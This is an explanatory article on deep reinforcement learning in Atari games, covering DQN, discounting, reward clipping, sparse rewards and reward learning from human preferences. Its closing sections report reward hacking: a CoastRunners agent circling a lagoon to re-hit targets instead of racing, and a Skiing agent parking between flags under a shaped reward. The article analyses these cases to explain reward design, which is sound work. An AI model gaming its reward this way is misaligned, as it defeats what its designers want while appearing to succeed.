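# Deep reinforcement learning from Atari scores and from human preferences

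## Reinforcement learning, rewards and Atari games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes an action, observes what happens and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play backgammon, Go and dozens of video games well, and AI companies now use it to train language models.

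Reinforcement learning requires a reward. In the Atari game Pong, the score changes whenever the ball gets past a paddle, and a program can pass that change to the agent as a reward of +1 or −1. A simulated robot that should do a backflip has no such score. The physics simulator computes the position and speed of every joint, but none of those numbers measures how good the flip was, and there is no obvious formula for calculating that from them.

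In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at the AI company DeepMind trained a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), to play seven Atari games from the screen image and the score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the same seven games but made the problem harder by hiding the score from the agent. People watched pairs of clips, each less than two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A second neural network learned a reward from their choices. The same procedure also produced the backflip.

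### One game of Pong

Atari's Pong is a crude version of table tennis. The agent controls the right paddle and the game controls the left one. The first side to reach 21 points wins.

Everything outside the agent is the *environment*, which here means the game. At each time step, the agent receives an *observation* and sends back an *action*. The observation in Pong is the picture on the screen. Mnih and colleagues gave their agent only the pixels, without access to the game's internal state, such as the coordinates of the ball and the paddles. A single picture shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so Atari agents usually receive the last four frames together.

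The actions are joystick moves. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* documentation, which describes the version researchers use today, lists six: do nothing, press fire, push right or left, and push right or left while pressing fire. Most agents choose an action only on some frames. The 2013 agent chose one on every fourth frame of Pong and repeated it in between, making 15 decisions a second at 60 frames per second.

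A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. In Pong, one policy is to keep the paddle level with the ball. Another is to move the joystick at random, which is roughly how an untrained agent starts. A policy can also assign probabilities to the actions rather than pick one. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy depends on the weights of a neural network, and the agent learns by changing those weights.

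The *reward* in Pong is +1 on the step when the ball passes the opponent's paddle, −1 on the step when it passes the agent's own, and 0 on every other step, which is nearly all of them. A well-placed shot earns its +1 only after the ball has crossed the screen, and by then the agent has taken several more actions that made no difference to the point. Mnih and colleagues saw this delay, which in some games runs to thousands of steps, as one of the main obstacles to using neural networks for reinforcement learning. The networks that had succeeded at recognising images or speech had learned from examples labelled with the right answer.

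An *episode* is one complete run, from a reset to a natural end. In Pong it lasts from 0–0 until one side has 21 points. In games with several lives, it usually lasts until the player loses the last one. The sum of an episode's rewards is the result of the game, which in Pong is the agent's points minus the opponent's, between −21 and +21. Mnih and colleagues reported Pong scores of −20.4 for random play, −3 for an expert human player with about two hours on the game, and 20 for DQN. An average of 20 means the computer opponent scored about one point per game.

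### Discounting

At any given step, what matters for choosing an action is the reward still to come. The *return* is the sum of future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. A *discount factor*, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the episode ends at step $T$, the return from step $t$ is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

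Take γ = 0.99, the value that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari. Suppose the agent wins a point 20 steps from now and loses the next one 80 steps from now, and ignore whatever happens after that. Every other reward is 0, so only two terms survive:

$$R_t = 0.99^{20} \times (+1) + 0.99^{80} \times (-1) \approx 0.818 - 0.448 = 0.370$$

If the agent loses the first point and wins the second, the return is −0.370. The score is 1–1 in either order, but the returns differ because discounting gives the earlier point more weight.

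The return counts only rewards from the current step onward. One step after the agent wins its point, the +1 is no longer in the sum. Only the coming loss remains, now 59 steps away, so the return is about −0.553. DQN also depends on a property of the formula, which is that the return at one step equals the reward at that step plus γ times the return at the next.

A discount factor of 0.99 compounds at every step, so at 15 steps a second, a point half a minute away counts for about a hundredth of a point won now. Yet researchers judge Atari agents by their undiscounted score. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) defend training with a discount on empirical grounds. Agents that learn to maximise the discounted sum generally do better on the undiscounted one too, and discounting removes any reason to delay scoring.

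### The Arcade Learning Environment

The Atari experiments of 2013 and 2017 both ran on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) introduced it as a common testing ground for agents meant to handle many different tasks. ALE is built around Stella, an emulator that imitates the Atari 2600 console closely enough to run the original games, and adds an interface for learning programs. The agent sends an action, and ALE advances the game and returns the next frame, the reward and a signal if the game has ended.

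The frames are 210 pixels high and 160 wide, in a palette of 128 colours. The joystick has nine positions, counting the centre, and one button, which makes 18 possible actions, though many games respond to fewer. The reward is the change in the game's score from one frame to the next. If the score in the submarine game Seaquest goes from 100 to 120, the reward is 20. If the score does not change, the reward is 0, even if the player has made a skilful move.

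The reward comes from the on-screen score, which each game's makers designed, so its size varies enormously between games. The expert player in the 2013 experiments scored −3 on Pong and 28,010 on Seaquest. Nearly all Atari agents therefore rescale rewards in some way before learning from them, as Machado and colleagues note.

Machado and colleagues give three reasons for testing learning methods on old Atari games. The games differ enough from one another to require general ability, people find them interesting and hard, and an independent party made them. The last reason matters more than it may seem to, because a researcher who designs both the learning method and the test can shape the test to suit the method, perhaps without noticing. The games' designers weren't thinking about neural networks, and the games already had scores, so researchers didn't have to design one for the experiment.

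Atari games were also attractive because, unlike a robot arm, they can run much faster than real time. The console produced 60 frames a second, and the emulator can produce up to 6,000. Mnih and colleagues trained on 10 million frames per game, which is about 46 hours of play at normal speed. At its fastest, the emulator can produce that many frames in under half an hour, so the neural network's computation takes up most of the training time.

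The platform has a weakness that matters when comparing scores. An Atari 2600 has no source of randomness, so the same sequence of actions always leads to the same game. An agent can score well by memorising one good sequence without learning to react to anything. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues proposed "sticky actions", where the game occasionally ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the previous action. In the current version of Pong this happens with probability 0.25. The 2013 experiments predate sticky actions, but their agents took a random action 5% of the time during evaluation, which also disrupts a memorised sequence.

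None of this slowed the adoption of ALE. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* counted hundreds of papers that had used it by 2017, and *OCAtari* (2023), which adds object detection to the games, calls them the most common environments for testing reinforcement learning algorithms. Hugging Face's *Atari Environment*, a current package for training agents, offers more than 100 of the games, according to its documentation.

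ALE was also useful for research on human preferences because an experimenter can withhold the score from the agent and still record it. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gives this as a reason for working with games. The hidden score, which the paper calls the true reward, shows how well an agent has done at a task whose goal it had to learn from people. A backflip has no such score, so somebody has to watch the video to judge it.

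### The reward as an input

In the 2013 paper's learning loop, the agent acts, the emulator returns a reward and a new image, and the program stores both in memory and then updates the network. The reward is just a number, so the update works the same way whether that number comes from a game cartridge, a formula or a person at a keyboard.

If every reward in Pong is multiplied by −1 and the rest of the code stays the same, the same algorithm will train an agent to lose. Because of discounting, the agent will favour losing quickly. Training will still have succeeded as measured by reward. The algorithm only maximizes the reward it is given, so the people who set up the task have to judge whether that reward represents something anybody wants.

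The designers of Atari games decided decades ago what earns points, and the Farama Foundation refers users to each game's original manual for the details. Christiano and colleagues instead assume that the environment produces no reward and that a person has to supply the goal. Once their reward model provides the rewards, they write, the task is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and any suitable algorithm can be applied to it.

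Both approaches assume that a numerical reward can express the goal, whether that reward comes from the game score or is learned from people. This unproven assumption is called the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of three dogmas that have shaped the modern field.

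### From 2013 to 2018

The ALE paper appeared in June 2013 and the DQN paper in December. DQN outperformed the earlier learning methods on six of its seven games and beat the human expert on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. The result surprised people who worked on games. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, recalls that most of them had thought neural networks too slow and too inaccurate to be useful, and that many master's theses by students who tried them anyway had confirmed this view.

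An extended version, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* in 2015. Machado and colleagues describe its algorithm as the first to reach human-level control in a large fraction of Atari games. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined deep reinforcement learning with a search through possible moves, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Go, like the Atari games, has a built-in reward, because its rules determine who has won.

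Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, opened their 2017 paper by observing that reinforcement learning had succeeded in domains with a well-specified reward, but that many tasks have none. They used the same seven Atari games as the 2013 paper and blacked out the score on the screen so that the networks could not read it. For these games they used A2C, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, instead of DQN, because they expected it to cope better with a reward that keeps changing as people give more judgments. Differences between the 2013 and 2017 scores therefore cannot be attributed to the source of the reward alone. A fairer comparison is between the 2017 paper's results for A2C trained on the game's score and A2C trained on a learned reward.

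Ibarz and colleagues (2018) returned to an agent based on DQN and added demonstrations, which are recordings of a person playing. They used six of the original seven games, leaving out Space Invaders because they had no demonstrations for it, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three new games, an agent exploring on its own seldom gets far enough to produce clips worth comparing. Demonstrations also carry more information than choices between clips, which they estimated yield only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. In their experiments, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

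## How a deep Q-network learns from the game score

For a given screen, DQN outputs one number for each available action. This number, called the action's *Q-value*, estimates the return the agent will collect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Learning accurate Q-values is hard because nobody can give the network the correct values, so it has to learn them from the rewards alone.

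### The Bellman equation

Let $s$ stand for the situation the agent is in, which for Atari means the last few frames, and $a$ for an action. Mnih and colleagues define the optimal Q-value as

$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a, \pi\right]$$

where $R_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$, $\pi$ is a policy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over anything random in the game or the policy. The definition isn't much use for calculation, because it asks for a maximum over every possible way of playing. But Q-values obey the same kind of step-by-step rule as returns, called the *Bellman equation*:

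$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

$s'$ is the next situation, and $a'$ stands for any action available in it. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action at the next step.

A program can find the Q-values by starting with every estimate at 0 and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. Suppose the agent in Pong has just hit a shot that will pass the opponent's paddle 20 steps later, and that nothing after the point counts. The first round of updates raises the estimate for the final step to 1. The next round raises the estimate for the step before it to 0.99. The 21st round raises the estimate for the shot to $0.99^{20} \approx 0.818$, which is the discounted value of a point 20 steps away.

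Q-values let the method handle the delay between a good shot and the point it earns. They also distinguish actions that affect the score from those that don't. While the ball is crossing the screen, every joystick move has the same Q-value because none of them affects the point. When the ball reaches the paddle, the values differ because a paddle in the wrong place misses the ball.

These rounds converge on the optimal values when a table holds one entry for every pair of situation and action. A table can't be used for Atari because DQN's input consists of 28,224 pixel values, which allow far too many possible situations to list. A table also can't apply what was learned from one screen to a nearly identical one. Mnih and colleagues therefore used a neural network to estimate the Q-values.

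### One update with numbers

Write $Q(s,a;\theta)$ for the network's estimate, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Every action leaves the program with four pieces of data: the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. From these it computes a *target*,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta)$$

and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the target and the current estimate:

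$$L = \left(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2$$

If the game ended on that step, no next situation exists and the target is just $r$.

Suppose the agent has won a point, so $r = 1$, with γ = 0.99. The network's best Q-value on the next screen is 2.0, and its current estimate for the action taken is 2.5. Then

$$y = 1 + 0.99 \times 2.0 = 2.98, \qquad y - Q = 0.48, \qquad L = 0.48^2 \approx 0.23$$

The estimate was too low. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, which here raises the estimate. A program with a table might move the entry a tenth of the way to the target, to 2.548, and leave the other entries unchanged. In a network, each weight contributes to many estimates, so raising this one also shifts the Q-values of other actions and other screens. These shared weights allow DQN to handle screens that weren't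 in its training data, but they also make training fragile.

If only the reward changes, to $r = 0$, the target is 1.98, so the estimate of 2.5 is too high by 0.52 and the same update lowers it. With $r = -1$, the target is 0.98 and the estimate is too high by 1.52. The screens, the action and the network are the same in all three cases, but the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action with the original reward and less likely with the other two.

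In the target, only $r$ carries information about what the agent is supposed to achieve. The discount factor is a constant that the programmer sets, and the maximum is the network's own output. The next screen comes from the game, but it shows only what happened, not whether it was good. If $r$ were 0 at every step, a network that output 0 for every action on every screen would satisfy the Bellman equation and have zero loss, but it would rank no move above any other.

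About two-thirds of the target in the example, 1.98 out of 2.98, is the network's own guess. In supervised learning the right answers are fixed before training, but DQN's targets change whenever its weights change. Early in training the guesses are useless because the weights are random. Information about the actual score enters the targets only on steps with a nonzero reward, then spreads back to the guesses for earlier steps.

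### The full algorithm

Mnih and colleagues call their procedure deep Q-learning with experience replay. The program creates a network with random weights and an empty *replay memory*. Then it starts a game and repeats these steps:

1. Shrink the latest frames to a standard size and compute a Q-value for each action.
2. With probability ε (epsilon), pick an action at random. Otherwise pick the action with the highest Q-value.
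3. Carry out the action in the emulator, and record the reward and the next screen.
4. Store the situation, action, reward and next situation in the replay memory as one *transition*. Once the memory is full, overwrite the oldest.
5. Draw 32 transitions at random from the memory.
6. Compute the target $y$ for each of the 32.
7. Take one gradient step to reduce the squared loss on them.

When the game ends, the program starts another and keeps both the weights and the memory. The program doesn't prioritize the newest transition in training. With a million frames in the memory, that transition will seldom be among the 32 drawn on the step when it is stored. But the program will draw the average transition about 32 times before discarding it.

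### Keeping the training stable

All of the mathematics predated 2013. Two decades earlier, TD-Gammon had combined a neural network with a similar learning rule, learned backgammon by playing itself, and played better than people. Attempts to repeat its success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore. Theorists then showed that Q-learning with a neural network can diverge, meaning that its estimates grow without limit instead of settling. According to Mnih and colleagues, most of the field went back to linear functions, which had better guarantees of convergence.

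Their main remedy was *experience replay*, which means training on random draws from a memory of past frames. Without it, the network would train on consecutive frames, which are nearly identical, and would fit itself to whatever part of the game is on screen. Feedback loops can also form. If the network rates moving left highest, the agent spends its time on the left of the screen, and most of the training data comes from there. If the network then starts to rate moving right highest, the data shifts to the right too. Drawing from a million frames averages the training data over many past games and versions of the policy.

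Most of the stored moves come from older versions of the policy, so replay needs a learning rule that can use them. Q-learning can, because its target contains the value of the best next action, not of the action the agent actually took next. One weakness is that replay samples transitions uniformly, so a rare transition that won a point is no more likely to be drawn than one in which the ball only moved across an empty screen. Mnih and colleagues suggested that a later version might favour the transitions from which the agent could learn the most.

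The agent also has to explore, because if it always followed its untrained Q-values, it could repeat one useless move forever and never find out which moves score. Mnih and colleagues had it move at random with probability ε, which they set to 1 at the start, lowered steadily to 0.1 over the first million frames, and left there.

The program converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 110 by 84 pixels and crops it to an 84-by-84 square around the playing area. The crop was necessary only because the graphics-card code required square images. The network's input is a stack of four such frames. Two convolutional layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the input to pick out local patterns. The first layer has 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, and the second has 32 filters of 4 by 4. Next come a layer of 256 units and an output layer that gives one Q-value for each action,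 of which there are between 4 and 18 depending on the game. DQN computes all the Q-values in a single run, whereas some earlier designs took the action as an input and had to run the network once per action. The layer sizes imply fewer than 700,000 weights.

Choosing an action takes much more computation than running the emulator for a frame, so acting on every fourth frame lets the agent play roughly four times as many games in the same time. In Space Invaders, the lasers blink and were invisible at every fourth frame, so Mnih and colleagues used every third frame instead. Everything else about the network and the training was the same for all seven games. To make one learning rate work for all of them, they also clipped every reward to +1, 0 or −1, which removes the difference between large and small rewards.

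The method had no proof of convergence, but none of the training runs diverged. The average score per game jumped around during training because a small change in the weights can send the agent to different parts of the game. The average Q-value on a fixed set of screens rose much more smoothly. Rising Q-values alone are weak evidence of learning, since a network can overestimate them. In Seaquest, at least, the predicted values matched events in the game. The value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back once the enemy was gone.

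### Seven games in 2013

The table below shows average scores for random play and DQN, and the median score for the human expert. The last column gives DQN's score on a scale where random play is 0% and the human expert is 100%.

| Game | Random | DQN | Human | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
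| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

Mnih and colleagues describe DQN's Beam Rider result as close to human performance, which overstates a score a little over half the expert's. DQN fell far short of the expert in its three weakest games, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which they attribute to these games rewarding strategies that play out over long periods. The comparison favors DQN in one respect, since it had more than 20 times as much practice as the expert.

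DQN scored higher on all seven games than the best earlier agents of its type, even though it had to learn to detect objects from the pixels. The earlier agents used features that researchers had designed for Atari, for instance by treating each of the 128 colours as a separate image, since games often draw each kind of object in its own colour. They averaged −17 in Pong and 6 in Breakout. A different kind of program, an evolutionary method with a hand-built object detector, beat DQN only in Space Invaders, where it reached 1,720 against 1,075 for DQN's best single game. However, that method searched for one fixed sequence of moves that exploits the game, and Mnih and colleagues doubted that such a sequence would still work under random disturbances.

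### Forty-nine games in 2015

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2015) extended the test to 49 games. It also made one important change to the algorithm by adding a *target network*, a frozen copy of the main network.

Consecutive screens look alike, so in the earlier example, an update that raises the estimate of 2.5 tends to raise the values on the next screen too. If the best of those goes from 2.0 to 2.1, the target rises from 2.98 to about 3.08, so the update that raised the estimate has also raised its target. This can lead to oscillation or divergence. In the 2015 version, the program computes targets from the frozen copy, so the target stays at 2.98 until the program refreshes the copy after a set number of updates. Performance dropped when the researchers switched off replay or the target network, and also when they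 replaced the deep network with a single linear layer.

The enlarged network had three convolutional layers and a layer of 512 units, and trained for 50 million frames per game, about 38 days of play. Each game had its own network, trained from scratch with the same settings. Those settings came from an informal search on five games, all also in the 2013 set, and stayed fixed for the other 44.

In games with several lives, the program also treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode during training. The target for a fatal move is then just $r$, with no future reward added, so the agent learns to give such moves a low value even though the score hasn't dropped. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) argue in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that this is game-specific knowledge and gives an unfair advantage over agents trained without it.

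DQN outperformed the best existing learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 of the 49, it scored above 75% on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester's score is 100%. Those 29 can include games that the tester played better, since a score of 76% is enough to count. "Human-level" here therefore means broadly comparable to one particular person.

That person practiced each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, without sound and without being able to pause or save. Human reference scores are not very stable. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the ones that researchers now use. The Pong score is 14.6, compared with −3 for the 2013 expert. The Seaquest score rose from 28,010 to about 42,055, while the Q*bert score fell from 18,900 to 13,455.

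The 2015 paper also illustrates Q-values with an example from Pong. When the ball is heading towards the agent's paddle, every action has a value of about 0.7. As the ball gets closer and the paddle is too low, the value of moving up stays high, but the value of moving down drops to −0.9 because moving down would now lose the point. After the agent returns the ball, the values climb towards 1 as the ball nears the opponent's edge. The network learned these values without labels for any of the positions, using only a reward that arrives when a player scores.

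Some of what the agent learned looks like strategy. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the trained agent digs a tunnel at the side and sends the ball behind the wall, where it bounces around and clears bricks by itself. The agent did poorly at Montezuma's Revenge, which needs longer planning and gives its first reward only after a long series of correct moves.

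### Atari agents since DQN

Researchers improved the deep Q-network over the next few years. Rainbow, an agent from 2017, combined six of these improvements. One was prioritised replay, which draws a transition more often when the network's prediction for it was badly wrong, much as Mnih and colleagues had suggested. Another was to predict the whole distribution of possible returns instead of their average. Rainbow's median score across the Atari games was about 200% on the human scale.

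An agent with a high average score across games can still fail completely at some of them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to plan ahead. MuZero scored about 455,000 in Beam Rider, compared with about 17,000 for the human reference and 4,092 for DQN in 2013. But it exceeded the human reference in only 51 of 57 games, and in Venture it did no better than random play.

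*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to pass the human reference on all 57 Atari games. The agent learns 32 policies at once, which differ in how much weight they give to later rewards and to exploring unfamiliar situations. To encourage exploration, the program adds its own reward for novelty to the game's reward. A separate controller tracks which policies are earning the most points and uses those more. Although Agent57 passed the human reference on every game, its median score was lower than MuZero's, at 1,933% against 2,382%.

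Agent57 passed the human reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but it needed 78 billion for Skiing, which is about 41 years of play at normal speed. The whole reward in Skiing comes at the end of the run, so the agent has to connect a gate missed early on with a penalty much later. Later agents needed fewer frames, though the gain varied between games. MEME, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), scored about 862,000 in Asterix after 200 million frames, more than Agent57 after 90 billion. In Alien, MEME was still at a third of Agent57's score after a billion frames.

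Whether any of these agents is superhuman depends on which human it is compared with. Toromanoff and colleagues collected world records for 58 Atari games and measured them on the usual scale, where a tester with two hours of practice scores 100%. The median record was 4,400%. When the record counts as 100% instead, Rainbow's median falls from about 200% to 4.2%. With sticky actions, the full set of joystick moves and no signal for lost lives, it falls further, to 2.6%.

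In Breakout, the Dreamer agent from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) scored 384, about 13 times the human reference of 30 but less than half the record of 864. Across all the games, Dreamer's median score was 830% when normalized by the human reference, while its mean was 38% when normalized by the records. The record-based mean capped each game at 100% so that a few very high scores could not offset low ones.

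The agent LBC, introduced by Fan, Zhuang and colleagues in *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), came closest to the record holders. It beat 24 world records within a billion frames, and its mean score on the human scale was over 10,000%. Lin's *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) caps each game at 200% of the record and gives LBC a mean of 77% and a median of 65%. Agent57, which had passed the ordinary human reference in every game, has a median of 44%. Lin concludes that agents are now competent at every game but far short of mastery. That seems right, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because people set many of the records over several hours of play, while researchers have often stopped an agent's game after 30 minutes or even five.

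Recent work has tried harder to get good results from modest resources. In 2019, Toromanoff and colleagues needed almost a week on one graphics processor to train an agent on a single game for 200 million frames. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, did the same within a day on a desktop PC. They gave a descendant of Rainbow a memory of the last 160 observations, whereas DQN uses four frames. To limit the computation, an image-recognition network that doesn't change during training summarises each old frame once, and the program stores the summary. The memory raised the average score over the middle half of the games by 36%. As they describe it, this family of agents still trains towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

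Reinforcement learning agents trained on the score of a single Atari game can still outplay general-purpose AI models at that game. *AtariBench* (November 2026) tested models that take in images and text, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 games. Such agents were publicly available for 16 of the games, and they came first in 14 of those. The test lasted only 30 seconds per game, so it measures quick reactions more than long-range planning.

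Long-range planning remains difficult for the specialists too, at least on an ordinary training budget. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tested an agent called Wayfarer on ten games where progress has historically been slow. Wayfarer builds on Rainbow's components and learns reusable skills, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder, that it can select like single actions. After 200 million frames in one copy of each game, its median score was 69% of the human reference and its mean was 54%. It clearly outperformed Rainbow and did about as well as Dreamer. In Pitfall!, some of its skills could leap over holes and cross a deadly puddle, but neither Wayfarer nor any agent it was compared with finished with a score above zero.

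## How well the game score expresses what a player should do

Researchers often say that Atari games have a clear reward function, a phrase that combines at least five properties. The reward is *automatic* if a program can compute it without a person watching. It is *available at every step* if the agent always receives a number, even if that number is 0. It is *consistent* if the same play always earns the same reward. It is *frequent* enough if an agent that still plays badly sometimes receives a nonzero reward. It is *faithful* if collecting more of it means doing more of what people want.

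Every Atari game has an automatic, consistent score that is available at every step, so DQN could train for millions of frames without a human judge. The points for an event may depend on what came before, as Mnih and colleagues note, but identical games always produce the same score. People judging the same clip can disagree with each other or with their own earlier verdicts. How often the score changes and how well it reflects what a player should do depend on the game.

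### Sparse rewards

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that even in Pong, an agent moving at random takes about 2,230 steps on average to win a point. The computer opponent easily returns flat shots, so the agent has to hit the ball with the outer three pixels at either end of its paddle. They estimate that this happens on about 3% of attempts, so a point takes about 33 attempts of 60 steps each, or roughly 2,000 steps. Points are still frequent enough to learn from. An agent making 2.5 million decisions would win more than a thousand points even if it never improved, and lost points also give it information.

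Montezuma's Revenge is much harder. In the first room, the player has to climb down a ladder, get across a gap, climb down again, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to a key. The score doesn't change until the player gets the key. A player who falls or touches the skull loses a life and the progress made so far. Even if the route took only 20 correct choices and random play got each one right a third of the time, the agent would reach the key about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

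The 2015 version of DQN scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, the same as random play. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) reports that an improved version, Double DQN, also scored 0 after 200 million frames, against 4,753 for the human reference. If the replay memory contains no reward, a network that outputs 0 everywhere has no error to correct. Treating a lost life as the end of the episode doesn't help, because it sets the target for a fatal move to 0, which is already the target for every other move.

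Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge are sparse, but the score still defines which of two agents played better, and an agent that stumbles on the key gets points for it. The difficulty is finding those points, and researchers can address it with better exploration, more frames or recordings of a person playing. The simulated backflip has no score for an agent to find, however long it explores.

One remedy for sparse rewards is *reward shaping*, which means adding smaller rewards along the way. When Delfosse and colleagues also rewarded their Pong agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball, the wait for a winning shot fell from about 2,230 steps to 820. But a shaped reward can be a less accurate measure of what the player should do. In Skiing, the reward for passing the gates comes only at the end of the run, so they added one based on the skier's distance from the next two flags. The agent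 learned to stop between the flags and stay there. It skied down the slope only after they added a reward for speed as well.

### What DQN optimised instead of the score

Mnih and colleagues clipped every reward to +1, 0 or −1 during training, but tested their agents on the real score. The clipped and real scores are identical in Pong but very different in Ms. Pac-Man, where van Hasselt and colleagues give the reward as 25 points for a pellet and 100 to 1,600 for a ghost.

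Suppose the agent can either eat three pellets, 5, 10 and 15 steps from now, or chase a ghost worth 1,600 points and catch it in 15 steps. With γ = 0.99 and the real score as the reward, the returns are

$$\text{pellets: } 25 \times (0.99^{5} + 0.99^{10} + 0.99^{15}) \approx 68, \qquad \text{ghost: } 1600 \times 0.99^{15} \approx 1376$$

With clipped rewards, each pellet and the ghost all count as 1:

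$$\text{pellets: } 0.99^{5} + 0.99^{10} + 0.99^{15} \approx 2.72, \qquad \text{ghost: } 0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$$

The ghost is worth about 20 times as much as the pellets by the real score, but clipping makes the pellets worth about three times as much as the ghost. An agent that learned its Q-values perfectly from the clipped score would therefore wrongly choose the pellets. As van Hasselt and colleagues put it, clipping makes the agent optimise how often it is rewarded instead of the sum of its rewards.

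Simply removing the clipping doesn't work, because one learning rate then has to suit every game. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that, without clipping, the typical size of the network's updates varied by a factor of more than a million across 57 games, so any single learning rate was far too high for some games and far too low for others.

Pop-Art instead keeps the real rewards and rescales the targets. The program tracks a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network to predict $(y - \mu)/\sigma$. Whenever μ and σ change, it also adjusts the last layer so that the predictions in real points stay the same. For example, if the network outputs 2 while μ = 0 and σ = 1, it predicts 2 points. If high targets then push μ to 5 and σ to 10, the same output would mean 25 points without this adjustment. Pop-Art changes the output to −0.3, which still means 2 points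 because −0.3 × 10 + 5 = 2.

Changing the reward visibly changed how the agents played. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent valued ghosts no more than pellets, whereas the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and raised the score from 2,711 to 4,964. In Centipede, the score rose from 5,409 to 49,066. But it fell from 60,142 to 589 in Star Gunner and from 8,339 to 4,870 in Time Pilot. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and did better in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute this to the discount factor, since at γ = 0.99 both agents look only about a dozen seconds ahead.

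Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was close to zero, so training on the real score didn't reliably produce a higher score. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, happens to suit the design of many Atari games. This lucky match wouldn't carry over to a task where one rare event matters more than everything else.

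Clipping also kept a small advantage when a single agent learned all 57 games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), such an agent reached a median of 110% of the human reference with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped rewards. Without PopArt, the same kind of agent barely reached 60% with clipped rewards and was close to 0% with unclipped rewards. Many later agents, including Agent57, replaced clipping with a function that compresses large training targets, as *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes, so a ghost still counts for more than a pellet.

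### High scores from unintended play

An agent trained on the exact game score can score highly while playing in a way nobody wanted. Checking whether the intended play would have scored higher helps explain why. If it wouldn't have, the problem is in the reward, because the agent did what it was rewarded for.

CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that did not run on the Atari, is the best-known case. A person playing it tries to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route, not from progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found an isolated lagoon and drove in circles, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. OpenAI had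 put the game in an internal benchmark for racing because it assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing.

DeepMind (2020) treats the targets in CoastRunners as a badly designed shaping reward. Shaping is safe when the bonus for each move is the change in some measure of progress, such as distance along the course. A boat that circles back to where it started then gains nothing overall, because the bonuses and penalties cancel. (With discounting, the formula needs a factor of γ to make this exact.) The targets give points again on every lap, so circling in the lagoon became the best policy. A better learning algorithm would only have found this policy sooner, because the fault was in the reward.

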